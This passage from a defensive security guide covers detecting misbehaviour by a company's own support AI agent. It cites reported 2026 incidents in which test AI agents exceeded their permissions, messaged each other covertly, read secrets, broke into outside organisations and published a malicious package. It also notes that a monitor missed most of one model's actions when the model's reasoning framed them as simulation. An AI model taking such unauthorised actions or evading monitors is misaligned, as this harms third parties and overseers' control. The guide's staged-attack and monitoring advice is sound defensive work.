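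Another monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning described the setting as a simulation, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the record of what the model did, the same monitor flagged about half. The support agent's rules should therefore depend on tool calls, row counts and email recipients, not on the agent's explanation of its behaviour.

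If the team saves the logs from its ten staged thefts, it can replay them against every new version of the exfiltration rule within minutes. A replay doesn't test the analyst's response, though, and it can't show how a new model would behave.

### Replaying other companies' incidents

A staged attack tests only the weaknesses its author thought of. To find others, the team can take a published incident and ask who noticed it, in which record, and how long after it began. The team then asks the same questions about a similar incident involving its own agent.

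The detection date has to stay separate from the disclosure date, because a company can announce a breach within a week of finding it after missing it for months. The dates below, all from 2026, come from the companies' own accounts.

| Incident | Began | Detected | Disclosed | Record that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, as Hugging Face saw it | 11 July | Between 13 and 16 July | 16 July | Security records from its own systems |
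| The same breach, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | Unusual identity-related calls in its research systems |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Transcripts of test runs |
| A fourth breach by an Anthropic model | January | August | After 31 August | Transcripts of test runs |

These cases don't show how long detection typically takes. They all took place during tests at two AI companies, which had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The table also leaves out breaches that nobody has found, so averaging its rows would probably make detection look faster than it is.

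### The Hugging Face breach from both sides

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security records flagged the breach by connecting several signals. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection only "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, the detection came roughly two to five days after the agents first obtained data from the company's servers.

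The agents worked through a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests the weekend slowed its response, although the company doesn't say so. The support agent's team should run at least one unannounced test on a Saturday.

Hugging Face first gave the attack records to commercial language models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It had to use an open model on its own machines instead. The support agent's team can check for this problem during a staged attack by asking the analysts to run the malicious manual through the AI tools they normally use.

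Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its systems from the attacking agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to the passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Those logs were the fullest record of the attack, but most victims can't count on finding the intruder's logs. In a staged attack, the team already knows everything the attacker did, so it can ask analysts to reconstruct the events from the company's logs alone and see what they miss.

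OpenAI had several chances to notice its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists these signs:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were |
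| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network | Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage in a shared service | Responders found unauthorised administrator access and closed it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about identity-related calls | Responders stopped the evaluation and, the next day, linked the agents to Hugging Face |

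The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach. It would score 3 on the support agent's scale because the rule fired but nobody stopped the activity. The responders correctly worked out that the activity came from a test, so they left it running. They needed a way to check whether the test was staying within its limits, which buying more logs or writing another rule wouldn't have given them. The support agent's company can provide one by telling analysts to contact the person named in the written permission before they close any alert as a test.

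Even after the last alert fired at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage.

OpenAI confirmed the link to Hugging Face in a conversation with the company. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the breach. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

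Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI is still the only source for the times. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. But their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, which was before OpenAI's alert of 19 July.

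OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but hard to judge, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened and doesn't state in its report how many false alarms it raises. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and the 27 June alert led to no action.

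A new OpenAI rule deals with that weakness more directly. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under a similar rule, pausing the support agent for half an hour would delay about 50 replies. That delay seems reasonable when the alert concerns forty customers' records, but not when it comes from a detection rule that raises several false alarms a day.

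### Breaches that went unnoticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic disclosed the incidents only six days after finding all three.

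The transcripts had contained the evidence all along, and people could search them quickly once they had a reason to. That scores a 2 on the support agent's scale. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organisations by the time it published its account, and they had done no better. Neither had noticed anything, although the models had used only basic techniques. In one case the models had got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a company shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that nobody has broken in.

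One of the incidents also included a silent block. A model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The removal prevented further harm, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own review in July.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a group that the July search had missed. One of those transcripts recorded a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Whenever the support agent's team records that a search found nothing, it should also record which sessions the search covered.

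Anthropic found the January breach only because it still had the transcript at least six months later. A company that deleted prompts after thirty days would have had no text to search.

Anthropic revised its explanation as well as its count. In July, it said the breaches were closer to operational failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it found that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. A team that replays an incident should note the date of the account it used and check for corrections before changing a score.

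### When the intruder is the company's own agent

None of these breaches needed an outside attacker. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that Hugging Face and OpenAI had described the same intrusion from opposite sides. The support agent's matrix has so far assumed that an outsider plants instructions for the agent. It should also cover an agent that does something harmful while trying to finish an ordinary task.

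The tactics can stay the same, because an agent that looks for a password without being told to is still engaged in credential access. The team can add a line to each row for "agent acting without an attacker" and check which rules would still fire. The rule on large queries would still fire, because it depends only on the number of records. The "Indirect prompt injection" rule normally would not, because it requires the agent to have read an outside document first.

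The matrix should also include any test copy of the agent. Developers often give a test copy fewer restrictions, and if it can reach the real customer database, it can do as much damage as the live agent. The test copy's logs should go to the same SOC as the live agent's.

To stage this kind of incident, the team can give the agent a task that it can't complete. OpenAI's investigation supports that choice. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. OpenAI's agents were unusually persistent and were working on hacking exercises, so the support agent may well behave better.

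In the staged run, a test customer asks for a copy of an invoice that doesn't exist. The team plants a document containing a fake administrator password where the agent's search can find it. The password works only on a dummy account that records every login attempt. If the agent tells the customer it can't find the invoice, the team has a result for the prevention column. If it tries the password, the team times how long the SOC takes to notice.

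## Assigning and tracking the gaps

None of the support agent's five observable rows has a score of 4, so each has at least one gap to close. The team should first find the cause of each gap, because the cause determines who can close it.

### Sorting gaps by cause

A row's detection score shows which step failed first, and each step usually belongs to a different team.

| Cause | Score it leaves | Usual owner | Example for the support agent |
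|---|---|---|---|
| No useful record | 0 | Application or platform team | The gateway's log doesn't show whether someone switched the content log off |
| Record not queryable | 1 | Logging team | Older retrieval records are in a cold archive |
| No rule that has fired in a test | 2 | Detection engineers | The initial access rule has never fired |
| No response in time | 3 | SOC | An analyst took 42 minutes to stop a staged theft, against a limit of 30 |
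| Vendor holds the record | 0 or 1 | Whoever manages the contract | The mail provider takes three days to supply its detailed log |

A gap's symptom can point to the wrong team. The detection engineers could rewrite the "Gateway logging disabled" rule for weeks without success, because only the gateway's engineers can fill the empty field. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US government health agency, requires its staff to find the root cause of a security weakness before recording it, so that they don't pay to treat the same symptom repeatedly.

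The cause of a slow response can also lie outside the SOC. In the staged theft, the alert waited in the queue for 27 minutes. If the analysts were busy with false alarms from another rule, the detection engineers should fix that rule. If only one analyst was on duty, the SOC manager has to decide whether to add another.

A row with two causes needs two gap records. For example, once the logging team fixes the archive, the persistence row will still have no rule that has fired in a test. That second gap belongs to the detection engineers.

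### One owner for each gap

Each gap should have one named owner who can order the repair or accept the risk of leaving the gap open. The owner of the archive gap should be the manager who controls the storage budget, because an engineer who can't approve more storage can only ask for it. The engineer can still do the work, and the record should name both people.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, similarly calls for "exactly one accountable party per component" in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). CoSAI argues that without assigned owners for detection, containment and repair, the parties blame each other and the response stalls when an incident crosses several parts of an AI system.

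There is also a case for sharing ownership of a gap, because a single owner may accept a risk just to avoid paying for the repair. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards that American federal agencies use. It includes an option for several officials to authorise a system jointly, which makes their decision about its risks more independent. NIST considers this most relevant to connected or shared systems and those whose information has several owners. The support agent fits that description because it reads documents and customer records that belong to different departments.

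That argument is stronger for accepting risks than for making repairs. Two people who share a repair can each assume the other is handling it. The company can therefore keep one owner for every gap but require the department whose customers or data would be harmed to also sign before anyone accepts a serious risk.

### Dividing responsibility with vendors

When an AI system fails, the model provider may blame the configuration, the cloud provider may blame its customer, and the application team may blame the model, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026). Its framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. In one of its examples, which is close to the support agent's exfiltration row, a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected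 database.

| Party | What CoSAI makes it accountable for | Who that is for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documentation of its known weaknesses | The model vendor |
| Cloud or platform provider | Protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' systems apart | The cloud provider |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on data access | The company |
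| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and maintaining incident response procedures | The company |

The company built and runs the support agent, so it has two of the four roles. CoSAI's division of responsibilities mostly concerns prevention, and the example doesn't assign anyone to notice the attack. CoSAI offers a sample prompt that readers can use to ask a language model who should do this, but the quality of the answer would depend on the model. The company has to assign detection to itself, because it runs the SOC and holds most of the logs.

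CoSAI also departs from its own principle of a single accountable party. For companies that build on a managed AI platform, as the support agent's company roughly does, it marks the customer's responsibility as "Shared" for three of the five layers and for retrieved documents, which would include the poisoned refund policy. The vendor can't know the correct refund limit, so the company should name one of its own managers for that gap.

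The division changes if the company changes how it gets its model. Oracle A-Team's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* points out that the cloud provider may not have built the model it hosts. A customer therefore needs to know whether the maker stays responsible for the model's integrity or the customer takes on that duty when it deploys its own copy. If the support agent's company moved to an open model on its own machines, it would have to reassign several vendor gaps to its own staff.

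CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to laws, contracts and company policy. It recommends that customers ask a model provider for documents such as model descriptions and the results of staged attacks, but its minimum list doesn't include logs. The person who manages the support agent's contract should therefore ask the vendor which logs it keeps, for how long, how quickly it will supply them, and whom to call at night. If the vendor will improve its terms only at renewal, the renewal date is a realistic deadline for closing the gap.

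*CA-5 Plan Of Action And Milestones*, from myctrl.tools, includes the supply-chain version of NIST's rule on tracking weaknesses, which calls for a separate plan for supply-chain risks. A matrix of 17 rows probably needs only a column that marks vendor gaps. The company may still have to answer to its customers for a security failure that a vendor causes. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

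### A gap record for the poisoned document

The record below is for the archive problem in the persistence row. The names and details are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Row and technique | Persistence, AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Found | 9 October 2026, in a timed drill |
| Cause | Retrieval records move to a cold archive after 30 days, and restoring them takes a day |
| Owner | Ruth Adeyemi, head of the logging team, who controls the storage budget |
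| Person doing the work | Tom Keller, logging engineer |
| Interim measure | Every morning, a script compares the agent's 20 most-read documents with their approved versions and alerts the SOC to any difference |
| Milestones | Price the storage by 23 October, move a year of records by 11 December, repeat the drill by 18 December |
| Due date | 7 January 2027 |
| Closing test | Within one hour, an analyst on an ordinary shift finds every session that read a two-month-old version of a document, and the tool calls that followed |
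| Accepted risk | Nobody can search records more than a year old, because the company deletes them |
| Acceptance expires | 7 July 2027 |

The interim measure is weaker than the repair. It would miss instructions in documents outside the 20 most read, and instructions that were already there when someone approved the text. It also doesn't help an analyst find the sessions that read a poisoned document. Passing the closing test would raise the row's score from 1 to 2. A higher score depends on the detection engineers closing their gap.

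This record resembles a plan of action and milestones, which American agencies use to track security weaknesses. Control CA-5 in SP 800-53, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, requires an organisation to document how it plans to correct weaknesses found in its assessments. It must update the plan with findings from later assessments, audits and monitoring, but can choose how often.

In its handbook, last reviewed in April 2023, CMS rejects milestones that only restate the goal, such as making sure someone reviews the audit logs. Its acceptable version has four dated steps: check that the policy requires the review, identify the system owner, provide training, and follow up to see whether the reviews are happening.

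Once CMS has reported a weakness to OMB, staff can't change the original due date. If they miss it, the weakness becomes "Delayed", and they have to add a reason and a new estimated completion date. If Ruth Adeyemi needs until March, her record should likewise show both dates, so a reader can see that the repair is late.

The time allowed to fix a weakness depends on its severity. CMS gives its staff 15 days for a critical weakness, 30 for a high one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one. The count starts when someone finds the weakness, so delaying the paperwork doesn't extend the deadline. The team treated the archive problem as moderate, which made the deadline 7 January, 90 days after 9 October.

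Every gap in a detection coverage matrix needs a test before it is closed, because a new rule or log may not work as its documents describe. The CMS handbook is less strict. It requires penetration testers, who attack a system with permission, to test the repair before closing a weakness they found, but other weaknesses can be closed with documents showing that staff have dealt with them.

A team can repair a gap or accept its risk. CMS's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, a summary reviewed in February 2026, describes the process as ending in either a timely fix or an informed decision to accept the risk. CMS reviews accepted risks at least once a year. The gap record goes further by giving each acceptance an expiry date, and the gap reopens if nobody renews the acceptance.

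NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and asked for comments on an outline about predictive AI by 13 February 2026, ahead of a first public draft.

### Choosing what to repair first

The team can rank its gaps with a simple formula:

priority = harm × exposure × (4 − detection score) ÷ cost

Harm is the damage an unnoticed attack could do, and exposure is how easily an attacker could attempt it. Each gets a score from 1 to 3. Effort is the number of working days the next repair would take. The scores and effort estimates below are illustrative.

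| Row | Next repair | Harm | Exposure | 4 − score | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense impairment | Fill the empty field in the gateway's log | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Initial access | Stage attacks to test the existing rule | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Exfiltration | Change how analysts choose which alert to open first | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Persistence | Make a year of retrieval records searchable | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1.8 |
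| Credential access | Test the response without warning the analysts | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

Defense impairment comes first, even though it requires a stolen administrator's account, because switching off the content log would hide other attacks too and the repair takes only a day. CMS similarly gives more weight to weaknesses that affect a whole organisation than to isolated ones.

The formula treats the steps between detection scores as equal, which they aren't, so the team should check whether small changes would alter the order. Changing any single harm or exposure mark by one leaves the first two rows in place but can reorder the other three, so the team can use its judgement about the order of those three.

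Dividing by cost favours quick repairs, so a gap that is expensive to fix could stay near the bottom of the list indefinitely. A due date prevents this, because the persistence gap must still close by 7 January even if cheaper repairs keep appearing above it. CMS also considers whether senior managers or outsiders are paying attention to a weakness. That is realistic, but a team that gives this attention too much weight will choose its repairs according to that week's news.

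### When prevention is the better repair

The next repair for a row can be something other than better detection. For exfiltration, the company could get more protection by limiting the agent's database account to the record of the customer who wrote in, because the agent works too quickly for an analyst to stop the first theft. Whoever runs the database would own that repair.

The team would stage the theft again and enter the result in the prevention column, for example "Blocked 10 of 10 attempts". The detection score would stay at 3, because it describes what would happen if the database limit failed, and the limit doesn't speed up the alert or the analyst. To find out whether the SOC would notice a blocked attempt, the team would need to write and test a rule for refused queries.

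The exfiltration owner might then reasonably decide that a faster response is no longer worth four days of work. The record should state that this decision depends on the database limit and expires after, say, six months or as soon as anyone changes the limit. Otherwise, a developer could widen the agent's access for a new feature without realising that the company had accepted a slow response because of the limit.

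### Exclusions that nobody removes

Each exclusion in a detection rule is also an accepted risk, although few teams record it as one. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, the August 2026 study of public Sigma rules, measured how long exclusions last. It examined 8,234 changes to the rules' logic over about nine years, and counted a change as a new exclusion if it made the rule ignore more events without matching any new ones.

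Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Most of the exclusions that maintainers removed had lasted less than a year.

Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection that covered a technique. The comparison included just 71 such exclusions, so it could have missed a modest difference.

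The researchers suggest that people usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt a review. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. In one example, a rule ignored every program in Windows' main folder for installed software. A note from the maintainer told users to replace the folder with the specific programs they used. The exclusion had stayed in the public rule for three and a half years, and anyone who copied the rule without reading the note would have got the exclusion too.

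One of the researchers checked the method by labelling 120 changes by hand. He couldn't decide 27 of them, and no second person checked his labels. Of the exclusions the method identified that he could judge, about 83% were real, and the method found an estimated 91% of all exclusions. The collection is public and shared, so a company that tunes rules for its own systems may behave differently. The study can't show that any particular exclusion was a mistake, since that depends on what is normal in the company using the rule.

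Its most practical finding is that 64% of the file names and locations in the exclusions would let an attacker running a program without special permissions avoid the rule by choosing a suitable name for it. The researchers recommend starting a review with exclusions that are both broad and easy to satisfy, which made up 12% of the total.

The support agent's team can apply the same test to its exclusion for the wholesaler with forty branches. An attacker could take over the wholesaler's email account, so it would be safer to ignore a large query only when all the records belong to the wholesaler. The exclusion should also have an owner and an expiry date, as the researchers recommend.

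### When scores go out of date

A score can become wrong without anyone editing the matrix. These changes should prompt the team to test again:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent responds differently to hidden instructions | The staged attacks behind each score of 3 or 4 |
| New tool | The agent can send data out by a route with no rule, such as text messages | The list of implementations, and a staged attack through the new tool |
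| Changed log format | An update renames a field, and a rule no longer matches anything | The check on each rule's fields, and one test alert for each rule |
| New catalogue release | A technique moves to another row, or a new one appears | The mapping of rules to rows |
| Staff change | Nobody left on the shift knows how to run a search, or a gap loses its owner | The timed drill, and the assignment of that person's gaps |

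After one of these changes, the team should keep the old score but write "retest due" beside it. If nobody has repeated the test within 30 days, the team should change the entry to "unknown". When a gap's owner leaves, their manager should own it until someone else takes it.

A fixed schedule alone isn't enough. Tarleton State University's *CA-5* requires the university to update its plans of action only every two years. MITRE updates ATLAS every month, so on that schedule the support agent's team would fall about 24 releases behind, and the vendor might replace the model several times between updates.

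A new catalogue release can require a lot of upkeep. In version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic, and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes how customers can repair their labels. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to correct the rules they wrote. They start with rules that refer to the withdrawn technique T1562, then read each remaining Defense Evasion rule and decide whether it detects someone hiding or someone disabling a defence. Finally, they update saved searches and dashboards that use the old labels.

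Old alerts keep their original labels. A search for TA0005 can return old Defense Evasion alerts alongside new Stealth alerts, and a chart of them over time would mix the two categories. Elastic's coverage page also leaves out custom rules that still have a retired label. If the support agent's rule about switching off logging has a retired label, the page will show less coverage until someone corrects it, even if the rule still works. Coverage will then appear to rise, although the SOC won't be any better at detecting attacks.

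### Reporting to management

Managers need to know which gaps are late and which scores no longer have recent evidence behind them. On 15 January 2027, an illustrative report for the support agent might contain:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaps past their original due date | 1: the retrieval archive, 8 days late, owner Ruth Adeyemi |
| Observable rows with no test in the past 90 days | 2 of 5: credential access and defense impairment |
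| Accepted risks that expire in the next 90 days | 1: slow response to exfiltration |
| Observable rows in which an alert has fired in a test | 3 of 5: initial access, credential access and exfiltration |

A manager can act on each of the first three lines by approving storage, making time for tests or deciding whether to renew an accepted risk. CMS sends a similar report to its parent department every month, with an explanation and a new estimated date for each delayed fix.

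A single coverage percentage, though easier to remember, becomes unreliable if someone's bonus or budget depends on it. In October, alerts had fired in tests for two of the support agent's five observable rows, or 40%. Suppose managers had demanded 80% by the end of the year. The team could have moved defense impairment to the gateway engineers' own list, leaving two of four rows, or 50%. It could then have marked persistence "unobservable", leaving two of three, or 67%. Finally, it could have tested the initial access rule with an email that the guardrail was certain to recognise and reported three of three, or 100%, without repairing a log or improving a rule.

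Each decision to remove or reclassify a row could look reasonable on its own. The report should therefore name every row and list any that the team has removed or reclassified since the last report. Someone outside the team should approve those changes. Under NIST's guidance on independent assessment, assessors similarly shouldn't assess their own work.

The number of rows without a recent test is harder to manipulate, but a team could still keep it low by repeating its easiest tests. Once a quarter, an analyst from outside the team could pick one row at random and choose which of its listed implementations to stage.
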